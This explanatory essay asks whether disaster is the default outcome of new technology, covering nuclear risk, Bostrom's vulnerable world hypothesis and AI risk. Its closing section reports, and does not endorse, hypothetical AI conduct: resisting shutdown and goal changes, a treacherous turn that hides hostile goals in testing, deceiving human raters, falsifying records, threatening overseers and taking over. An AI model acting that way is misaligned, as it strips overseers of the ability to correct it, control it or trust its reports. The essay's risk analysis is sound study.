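# Is Catastrophe the Default Outcome of New Technology?

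## What it means to call a disaster the default

The default outcome of a new technology is what would most probably happen under some assumption about how people respond to it. In arguments about nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered microbes and artificial intelligence (AI), speakers who use the phrase mostly claim that catastrophe is the default and that only deliberate effort can prevent it. Those who accept such a claim tend to conclude that carrying on as before amounts to choosing disaster. But the claim has no definite meaning until the speaker states the baseline, the human response that the prediction assumes, and speakers seldom do.

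In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 address, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told scientists that unless the nuclear powers accepted limits on their arms, starting with an agreement to stop tests, they faced "a certainty of disaster". Without an agreement, he said, the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have stocks of bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, nearer to midnight than ever before and declared, "Our current trajectory is unsustainable." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if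 people rush to create smarter-than-human AI, the most likely outcome is that it consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity.

Snow describes a possible world with no test agreement, a faster arms race and more nuclear states. Even in that world, officers would guard the weapons, governments would fear accidents, and allies would put pressure on one another. Snow doesn't say whether disaster would be certain despite all this or only without it. The Bulletin's word "trajectory" is unclear in the same way. If two governments sign an arms treaty next year, the treaty may be a departure from the trajectory or part of it. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to naming a condition, which is rushing, but rushing is a matter of degree. A company that races ahead while spending heavily on safety is rushing by some standards and not by others.

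### Three baselines

One baseline assumes that people go on building, selling and using the technology as if they had never heard of the danger. A prediction on this baseline describes the hazard without any response to it. Hardly anyone applies the baseline literally, because some responses are already under way by the time anyone makes a prediction. Careful analysts therefore state which responses they include and assume no others. In the glossary to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 synthesis report, for example, a baseline scenario assumes no policies to cut emissions beyond those already in force, legislated or planned. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with budget figures, takes a similar approach. CBO (2026) projects the federal budget as if tax and spending laws generally stayed as they are. Congress often changes those laws,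 so the projection serves as a benchmark for new bills.

A different baseline assumes that people respond to problems as they usually do. Engineers fix faults, customers abandon products that hurt them, courts award damages, and regulators write rules after accidents, all without any special campaign. A specific countermeasure is an action beyond this ordinary response that people take to prevent one particular disaster, such as a treaty banning a single substance or a research programme devoted to a single kind of failure. The boundary between the two is blurry and changes over time. The IPCC notes that the older term "business as usual" has fallen out of favour because it is hard to say what usual business would be over a century.

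The last baseline includes everything people will actually do, including the ordinary response and every specific countermeasure, each weighted by the chance that people take it. Actions people take because someone frightened them are also part of this baseline.

Predictions made early in the COVID-19 pandemic show how far apart these baselines can be. In March 2020, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) modelled the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States under several policies. Its most famous figures, quoted in the critical article *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, were 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did not suppress the virus. The best mitigation policy, which combined home isolation of suspected cases, quarantine for their households and distancing for the old and vulnerable, might halve the deaths.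 That still left hundreds of thousands of deaths, so the modellers preferred suppression, with measures strict enough to make the epidemic shrink. Each estimate assumed a particular response. The modellers also thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without any government order, so they did not expect the conditions assumed in the largest figures.

*Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change*, a study of daily deaths in 13 European countries from March to May 2020, estimates that voluntary changes in behaviour before any official guidelines lowered the rate of change of deaths by around 9 percentage points, compared with around 14 for government closures. A prediction that left out the voluntary changes would have missed an effect nearly two-thirds as large as that of the closures. Presumably many of those who stayed at home had heard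 the alarming forecasts, so even voluntary responses may owe something to earlier warnings.

The choice of baseline makes no difference for a disaster that nobody can influence. For example, astronomers can predict when the sun will swallow the Earth without making assumptions about what people will do.

### Worst case, most probable case and expected loss

The worst case is the most harmful outcome that anyone thinks possible, whatever its probability, but people often treat it as the outcome to expect. British emergency planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes extreme and implausible variants of a hazard and describes the worst one left. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) warns that such scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen", and its assessors judge separately how likely the scenario is within five years and how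 much harm it would do.

A future pandemic shows why officials judge impact and likelihood separately. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives it a catastrophic impact score, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms, and a likelihood of 5–25%. Officials rightly count that likelihood as high for an event of this size, but it still leaves at least a 75% chance that the scenario does not occur in the period they assessed, so a pandemic on this scale is not the default outcome.

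Expected loss is the sum of the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and it can be large even when the most probable loss is zero. If an invention has a 95% chance of killing nobody, a 4% chance of killing 100,000 people and a 1% chance of killing 10 million, the most probable number of deaths is zero, but the expected number is 0.04 × 100,000 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 104,000. The worst outcome accounts for 100,000 of these, despite its 1% probability.

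A society facing a small chance of a very large disaster could sensibly spend a great deal on prevention while expecting nothing to go wrong. So the case for acting against a danger can be strong even when disaster is not the default. An argument based only on the size of the harm gives a reason to take care, but no reason to think the harm will probably happen.

### Warnings and forecasts

A warning is a claim that disaster will follow unless people respond in a stated way, while a forecast gives the overall chance of disaster, taking people's likely responses into account. Yudkowsky and Soares explain their book's title as a warning. They do not intend it to convey complete certainty, and they compare themselves to someone who sees a friend lifting a vial of poison. A person who shouts "you'll die" means that the friend will die if they drink it, and hopes that they will put it down.

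Climate scientists have settled terms for the same distinction. Meereisportal, a German information site on sea ice, describes climate projections as "if X, then Y" statements and predictions as statements that something will happen. The IPCC likewise treats a scenario as one image of how the future can unfold, not as a forecast.

A little arithmetic connects the two kinds of claim. Write D for the disaster and R for an adequate response. The probability of the disaster is then

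P(D) = P(R) × P(D if R) + P(no R) × P(D if no R).

Suppose that the risk is 60% if no response comes, that an adequate response leaves a risk of 2%, and that the response comes nine times in ten. Then

P(D) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.018 + 0.060 = 0.078.

The 60% warning and the forecast of about 8% are both true, so two people who cite them against each other don't disagree about the facts. Disaster is more likely than not if nobody acts, which makes it the default in that sense, but it is far from the default once the forecast includes what people will do. Most of the 7.8% comes from the one case in ten in which the response doesn't come, so efforts to lower the risk further should start there.

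The forecast is very sensitive to the chance of a response. If that chance drops from nine in ten to one in two, the forecast rises to 31%, with the 60% and the 2% unchanged. Disaster becomes more likely than not only when the chance of a response falls below about 17%. Two experts can therefore agree about the technology and still give very different forecasts because they disagree about politics. Stefan Schubert, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people commonly show "sleepwalk bias", underestimating how far others will act to avoid a foreseen disaster. Differing assumptions about the response probably explain part of the spread in published estimates of AI risk. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives figures for an AI takeover from 7% to 75%, depending on the strength of the response.

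People can respond to a risk to different degrees, and the sum can include a term for each. Suppose the ordinary response alone leaves a risk of 25%. If there is a 70% chance that people add adequate specific countermeasures, a 20% chance that they stop at the ordinary response and a 10% chance that they do nothing, the forecast is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 12.4%. The same invention then carries a risk of 60% if nobody acts, 25% if people respond as usual, and about 12% when each possible response is weighted by its probability.

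A published forecast that accounts for how people will respond to a risk can change that response. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that a high estimate frightens people into acting and so becomes too high, while a low one reassures them and becomes too low. The essay suggests that climate scientists often sound more alarming in the popular press than in their papers because they fear that a forecast allowing for society's response would calm the worries that drive it. This is a conjecture about motives, and the essay cites no surveys or interviews to support it. It recommends publishing conditional predictions, one for each response, which stay accurate whatever people decide to do.

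A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that an unconditional forecast can often remain correct after it is published. In the worked example, the risk is 60% without an adequate response and 2% with one. Suppose the chance of an adequate response is 50% plus the announced risk, capped at 100%. Announcing 60% then makes the response certain, so the true risk falls to 2%. Announcing 2% brings a response only 52% of the time, so the true risk is about 30%. But announcing 19.6% brings a response 69.6% of the time, so the true risk is also 19.6% and the forecast is correct even though everybody has heard it.

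If the true risk varies continuously with the announced risk, there is always a figure a forecaster can announce that will still be accurate after people react to it. There may be no such figure if people's response changes abruptly. For example, if people do nothing when the announced risk is 30% or lower and respond fully when it is higher, the true risk is 60% after any announcement up to 30% and 2% after any higher one, so no announcement can be accurate. The forecaster can still correctly predict that the risk is 60% if people do nothing and 2% if they respond fully.

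### What would justify a default claim

Anyone who calls disaster the default needs first to identify a known mechanism, meaning a chain of causes from the technology to the harm that others can check step by step. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sketches such a chain for mirror life, which consists of cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. A mirror cell that copies itself could plausibly evade the normal controls on growth, spread through ecosystems and cause widespread death. But a plausible mechanism shows only that disaster is possible, and a default claim requires evidence that it is probable.

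Snow argues statistically that if enough states make enough bombs, some will explode through accident, folly or madness. This is sound if the chance of an explosion does not dwindle over time, but the ten-year limit also requires a yearly rate, which Snow does not give. At a steady 1% a year, an explosion is almost certain eventually, but the chance of at least one within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. For that chance to reach 90%, the yearly rate would have to be about 21%.

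The claim that disaster is the default also needs a stated baseline, because an unstated one can shift in the middle of an argument. A speaker may defend the claim on the assumption that nobody acts, where it is easiest to defend, and then draw a conclusion that would follow only from a forecast, such as that humanity is probably doomed. A critic can make the opposite mistake by answering a warning with the remark that people will surely do something. The warning was not a forecast, and it may be what prompts people to act.

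Anyone who calls a disaster the default must also explain why the ordinary response would fail or come too late. This is the hardest part of the case, because the ordinary response deals with a great many harms. It can fail because people need time to notice a problem, agree on its cause and change what they do, and the harm may become irreversible before they finish. It can also fail when the first accident is so large that nobody gets to learn from it, when the danger stays hidden until it is beyond control, or when those who could stop the harm profit from it and those who suffer have no say.

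The Bulletin gives one such political reason, that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China undermines the cooperation needed to reduce the risks. Snow's address contains another, although Snow uses it to argue that scientists have a duty to speak out. After twenty years as an official, Snow was losing "the power to say no", and other experts inside governments presumably lose it too. If the people who understand the danger best are the least free to object, an important part of the ordinary response is missing. But to support a default claim, such a reason has to be particular to the hazard. Rivalry between states and obedience within them affect almost every danger governments face, including those the ordinary response handles well, so a speaker who cites them must still explain why they would be decisive in this case.

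## The view that continued invention leads to disaster

Most people who call disaster the default have one technology in mind, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the case about invention in general. His 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are inventions that do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than wise policy, and that if the urn contains one, continued research will eventually draw it.

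### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which powers both reactors and atomic bombs. Atomic bombs turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that they had required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, and considers what Szilard could have done after discovering this.

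Secrecy would not last. Szilard could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and every explanation would spread the secret. If the US government closed university physics departments, the dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason until some worked it out, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. A ban on the ingredients would fail too, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant police surveillance. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

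The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks the real world came closer to Bostrom's story than it seems. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he estimates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. They are rare mainly because fissile material is scarce. This is not evidence that an easy route to mass destruction exists. Bostrom's story supports the claim that if such a route existed, ordinary institutions could not contain it, since anybody could get the ingredients and a few hundred willing people would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

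### What Bostrom claims is the default

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot police their territory well enough to stop practically every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
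- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states believe that vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many seek money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. A 15% death toll would be more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but far short of human extinction. Bostrom also describes a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the default is an existential catastrophe. He chooses the lower threshold because occasional destruction of whole regions would already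 be bad enough to justify drastic remedies.

The baseline is therefore the present kind of political order, with working police, courts, markets and treaties. It includes people's reactions to new technology, even specific countermeasures such as export controls, but not a change in the kind of government the world has, so the hypothesis is a warning rather than a forecast. Bostrom says it does not imply that civilisation is doomed. He regards its truth as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

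The definition also means that a danger is not a vulnerability if present institutions can manage it, however terrible it would be without them. In a note, Bostrom accepts that governments successfully dealt with ozone depletion by treaty. These successes cannot refute the hypothesis, which requires only one hazard that efforts like these would fail to contain, but they do suggest that such hazards are rarer than a list of frightening technologies would lead one to think.

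### How the ordinary response could fail

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by the way the disaster comes about, and each type comes with its own reason why ordinary institutions would fall short.

"Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the "apocalyptic residual", the people whom threats of punishment cannot deter, can carry it out. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. The danger depends on both ease and harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

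In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back, mainly submarine-launched missiles, so neither could gain much by attacking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Each side would know that striking first would leave it relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could start a war neither government wanted.

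Type-2b covers harm from many people who each do a little damage. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, in which the world would face 15 or 20 °C of warming instead of about 3 °C. Nobody in this scenario wants the disaster. Bostrom guesses that if an action would devastate civilisation when half the world took it, a gain of less than 1% of a year's income for each person might be enough to tempt that many people.

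A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that even careful and well-coordinated people would fail to prevent. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But in 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom argues that the calculations about the atmosphere could have contained a similar mistake.

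### What would count as leaving it

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and so harmful that he would class the result as an existential catastrophe itself. Changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from these dangers by only 5% or 10%, because for many possible technologies the remaining half would still be more than enough to cause disaster.

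That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. If the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom suggests governments could build the capacity and keep most of it on standby, which would already end one part of the semi-anarchic condition. Global governance would need the power to stop wars between great powers and to enforce limits on dangerous technology, even against states with strong reasons to refuse.

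Governments could also wait until a particular danger appears and act then. Bostrom doubts that they would have time, since treaties can take decades and a blogger might turn a laboratory's result into a public recipe within a week of publication. He uses the Cold War as evidence that they may also lack the political will. Both sides accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament, and the world had spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. This is only one case, and the ozone treaty is evidence against his view. The Cold War is also a difficult example for Bostrom because the world stayed semi-anarchic throughout and nuclear war never came.

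### The arithmetic of repeated risk

The claim that people will eventually draw a black ball has the same form as Snow's argument that some bomb will eventually explode. If each of n major inventions independently carries a probability p of devastating civilisation, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each invention has a 1% chance of causing disaster, 100 inventions give a 63% chance of disaster and 300 give 95%. The same formula explains why a few destructive people matter so much in the "easy nukes" scenario. If a million people have the means to destroy a city and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it, the chance that at least one does is also 63%.

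All this depends on p staying constant. Suppose instead that the first invention carries a risk of 1% and that the risk falls by a tenth with each invention, to 0.9%, then 0.81%. These risks add up to 10% however long the series continues, and the chance of at least one disaster never passes about 9.5%. If the risk falls more slowly, the sum may have no limit. For example, if the nth invention carries a risk of 1% divided by n, the sum grows without limit and disaster is eventually certain, though the chance that it has happened is still only about 13% after a million inventions.

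An argument from repetition therefore needs a reason to think that the risk doesn't fall, or falls too slowly to matter. One might expect it to fall because engineers learn from accidents and because, in some economic models, richer societies spend more on safety. But Bostrom points to biological tools that could let amateurs commit mass killings, and to experiments that create conditions with no precedent in nature. An invention also stays dangerous after its first use, because nobody can take it back. These considerations make a steady decline doubtful, but they don't show that p is constant, and Bostrom gives no estimate of it.

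Doubt about whether black balls exist also lowers the total risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the urn contains no black balls, and that otherwise each draw carries a 2% risk of disaster. The average risk on the first draw is 1%, as before. Over 100 draws, however, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or about 43%, and it can never pass 50%. Surviving 100 draws is certain if the urn has no black balls but has only a 13% chance if it does, so after surviving them, the probability that the urn contains any should fall from 50% to about 12%.

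### Why the record of survival is weak evidence

That calculation is a short version of the most natural objection to Bostrom, which is that people have been inventing things for thousands of years and civilisation is still here. Some inventions have contributed to disasters for particular peoples. European ships and weapons devastated indigenous peoples who had not invented them, and on one disputed account the Easter Islanders ruined themselves by felling their forests. But no invention has devastated humanity as a whole. How much this proves depends on how many inventions carried a real chance of disaster. If each carried a 1% risk, a run of 100 safe inventions would still happen 37% of the time, so such a run is weak evidence against that risk. A run of 1,000 at the same risk would happen about once in 23,000 tries. Nobody knows which number to use, though some inventions, such as the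 zip fastener, presumably carried no real chance of disaster.

A different reply is that survivors would find a clean record whatever the risk had been, since the dead keep no records. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. It received a mathematical treatment from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who were writing mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some past period, and observers have probability Q of surviving it. Among the histories that contain observers today, the share with a catastrophe is

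PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Only 1 in 11 of the histories with survivors would then include the catastrophe, so survivors who judged by their own past would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

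The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), pointing out that life's long survival is itself evidence of a low rate of disaster. Suppose life survived 22 periods containing two eruptions, each of which had a 90% chance of ending it, and the chance of an eruption per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Survival alone favours 1 in 11 by about 79,000 to 1, because at the higher rate life would almost never last so long. Among worlds that survive, finding as many as two eruptions favours 1 in 2 by about 15 to 1, because survivors at the lower rate would usually find none. Together, these favour 1 in 11, exactly the observed frequency, by about 5,000 to 1. Anyone who corrects for the anthropic shadow without counting survival itself uses only the second ratio, and so favours the higher rate.

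Thomas supports the argument by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth from safety. The Martian could have found a dead planet, so finding a living one is clearly evidence about the rate of eruptions. A person on Earth who knows the same facts should draw the same conclusion. Thomas expects this step to be controversial, and philosophers who think people should reason as if they had not yet learned who they are may object. But their objection requires a contested theory about one's own existence to override ordinary reasoning about chances, so it is hard to put much weight on the anthropic shadow.

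In any case, the dispute matters less for Bostrom's hypothesis than for extinction. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave 85% alive to record it. If observers had a 90% chance of surviving instead of 10%, the factor of 5.5 would shrink to about 1.06. The absence of such disasters from the history books is therefore real evidence, and the luck Bostrom appeals to has to be ordinary good luck.

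Nielsen gives a better reason to distrust the record, which is that future inventions may not resemble past ones. Some people argue that no form of matter could destabilise everything around it, because such matter would already have arisen by chance. Nielsen answers that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules, even over billions of years, whereas a designer who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. The same reasoning would apply to mirror life.

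### What nuclear near misses add

People can learn about a disaster that hasn't happened by studying near misses. Historians have found many incidents in which an accident or a crisis seems to have brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren, based on a set of such incidents, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, however, hold that the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

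These judgements can differ so widely because the number of incidents is easier to establish than the chance that each would have led to war. If there were 20 incidents and each had a 3% chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war was 46%. At 0.3% each, it was about 6%. A record of 20 incidents and no war rules out very high figures, since at 20% each it would occur only about 1% of the time. But it can't show whether the chance was 3% or 0.3%, because peace was fairly likely in both cases. An officer who declined to report a false alarm as an attack may have been the last safeguard against war, or one of several that would have prevented it.

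Near misses therefore show that the Cold War had more opportunities for catastrophe than the absence of war suggests. They support Bostrom's claim about luck only if there is independent reason to think the remaining safeguards were weak.

### Critics of the hypothesis

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who worked with Bostrom on the anthropic shadow, objects to Bostrom's urn. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, he remarks that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science and that the urn treats invention as a random process. Engineers build on existing technologies step by step, so Ćirković proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance to find the black balls before anyone draws them. Bostrom had already allowed that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, which would let people slow dangerous research and speed up protective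 research. But a reliable map would also help anyone who wanted a black ball, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information.

Ćirković also worries that the proposed surveillance could slide into totalitarian rule and embitter some of its victims enough that they want civilisation destroyed, which would enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in the Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about radicalisation, but the mechanism is plausible, and it matters because Bostrom's case depends on policing that lowers the danger overall.

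In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to the hypothesis on political grounds, as an uncritical embrace of the logic of security. They distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which are conditions that might lead to harm later. They argue that emergency powers have some natural limit when a threat justifies them, but that measures against risks can spread without end because possible harms are everywhere. They also fear that powerful states would pass off their own interests as those of humanity. Bostrom discusses the dangers of tyranny but does not say whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh them. The criticism concerns his remedy, and the default could be as bad as he fears even if the remedy were worse. Sears (2020), an earlier paper also titled *Existential security*, proposes another approach, combining mutual restraint and resilience with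 comprehensive capabilities for protection.

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but also presents a rival, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Many positions lie between the two. Which is right depends largely on whether simple and ungovernable recipes for mass destruction exist. That depends on physics and on accidents of history, such as which diseases human immune systems can already fight.

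### The defence-first answer

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, accepts that some technologies are dangerous but rejects the idea that safety requires central control. *d/acc* (2025) restates his programme, whose name stands for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should speed up technology but favour inventions that help them defend themselves over those that help them do harm. His main concern is superintelligent AI, which he thinks could bring doom or a permanent loss of human control if developers build it in the wrong way.

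In Bostrom's terms, a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable, so if defences arrive in time, devastation stops being likely and the world can remain semi-anarchic. Bostrom recommends developing protective technology first, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, but thinks this cannot help where attackers keep their advantage however far technology advances. There may never be an adequate defence against nuclear explosions. Buterin has argued that attackers can have the upper hand in one domain without winning overall, because defenders may be stronger in others. Cannon made castles useless, yet it is not clear that warfare as a whole favours the attacker more now than it did a thousand years ago. This argument is more reassuring about weapons whose users must expose themselves at some point than about a pathogen that one person could release unnoticed.

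The defences also need funding. Nielsen observes that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make markets favour protective technology. Safety is largely a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so private firms supply too little of it. Nielsen considers, as one remedy, taxing AI companies for the harm their products do, similar to a carbon tax. Setting the rate would be difficult because the harms that most concern Bostrom have not happened yet.

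## The view that advanced AI leads to disaster without special measures

Most of the disasters Bostrom describes would be caused by people, such as a terrorist with a weapon recipe or millions of drivers burning fuel. Some writers on AI fear that a machine would cause a disaster because of misalignment, meaning that it has goals or behaviour its makers did not intend and would not want. They argue that if companies use something like present methods to build AI far more capable than people, and take no measures beyond ordinary product safety, the AI will probably take control of the world or kill everyone.

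### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", not emotions. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system.

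His example, from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while switched off, so it would act to stay on. More energy and computing power would help it play better, so it would try to get them, regardless of whom this hurt. It would resist having its goal replaced, because it would then play less chess, and it would rewrite its own software to improve its play. Nobody programmed these behaviours. They follow from the goal, and would follow equally from a goal such as proving theorems. The general thesis that some subgoals, such as survival or acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal later became known as instrumental convergence.

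Omohundro expects simple prohibitions to fail. Engineers might block the robot's access to its own code, or give it something like a revulsion against changing itself. But if a change would serve its goal, the robot would try to get around either measure, perhaps by building a second machine to do the forbidden computations.

A real AI might start out as a muddle of rules and habits, so Omohundro uses an argument from economics to explain why it would come to pursue a goal consistently. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and fuel without ever being better off by their own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids all such losses only if it acts as though it gave every outcome a score and maximised the average score, weighted by probability. Evolution and markets remove only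 the inconsistencies that rivals exploit, but Omohundro thinks an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for all of its inconsistencies.

This explains why certain means would be useful to a machine with a goal, but it is less useful for predicting what particular machines will do. Today's chess programs do not resist being switched off, because they calculate moves on a board and have no representation of a power switch. To have a drive to survive, a system must be able to predict its own future, aim at results beyond the present game, and have some way to act on them. The pressure towards consistency may also be weak if an AI loses little by being inconsistent. A robot whose goal was to play well whenever its owner asked would lose nothing when the owner turned it off. The later arguments are largely about whether engineers could reliably give a machine a goal like that.

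Omohundro himself thought careful design could produce safe and even wise systems, and he assumed people would start working on it once they saw the problem. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalls that some audience members instead stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

### Bostrom on whether the default is doom

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) called "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom combines instrumental convergence with two other claims. One is that the first machine to greatly surpass people in intelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. The other, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. Such a machine would have reason to acquire unlimited resources, including those that people need to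 live. Bostrom concludes that the default could well be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

Bostrom also argues that testing, the usual way engineers check for safety, would fail because of what he calls the treacherous turn. A machine with hostile goals does best by cooperating while it is weak, so good behaviour in tests would not show that it was safe. Developers who relied on testing would become more confident as the danger grew. Much of the rest of the book is about methods of control, so the doom in the chapter's title is what Bostrom fears if nobody solves the problem of control first.

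The orthogonality thesis shows only that a very capable machine could have a terrible goal. It doesn't show that developers are likely to build one, and in 2014 nobody knew what method they would use.

### Cotra's account of training

By 2022 the method was clearer, and Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, described how it could go wrong. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered what would happen if a company trained one large neural network on a wide variety of difficult tasks, rewarding it according to human ratings and other measures of performance. She argued that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

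- Companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before the models could defeat all of humanity.
- This method of training is enough, at larger scale, to produce models that can advance science and technology by themselves.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. Training makes Alex good at planning and gives it a detailed understanding of the world, including that people are training it and how they judge its work. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honest work. Alex might tell them what they want to hear, or make a poor result look good. Training rewards this whenever it succeeds, and it also rewards Alex for appearing safe. Cotra calls this behaviour "playing the training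 game".

While Alex is confined to a laboratory, this does limited damage. Then Magma deploys many copies to do research, and they change the world faster than people can follow. Alex can now also get a high reward by falsifying records, threatening the people who give the rewards, or seizing control of the reward itself. Cotra argues that even if Alex has some other motive, taking over would give it security and resources to pursue that instead. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex is likely to become more patient rather than more honest.

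Cotra's assumptions about racing and basic precautions concern how people respond, and the steps between them concern the motives that training produces. She says she adopts those two assumptions to isolate the danger, not because she believes them, although she is also less hopeful than many safety researchers that companies will pause in time. Her baseline is therefore close to what Section 1 called the ordinary response. She argues that this response would fall short because it would fix only some of the problems. A company has to stop its model from insulting users or deleting their files, because otherwise nobody would buy it. But the training that fixes those faults does not remove the incentive to deceive, so commercial pressure for safety could end while the main danger remained. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at the time, uses the same baseline in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat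 Humanity?*, where he describes disaster as likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)".

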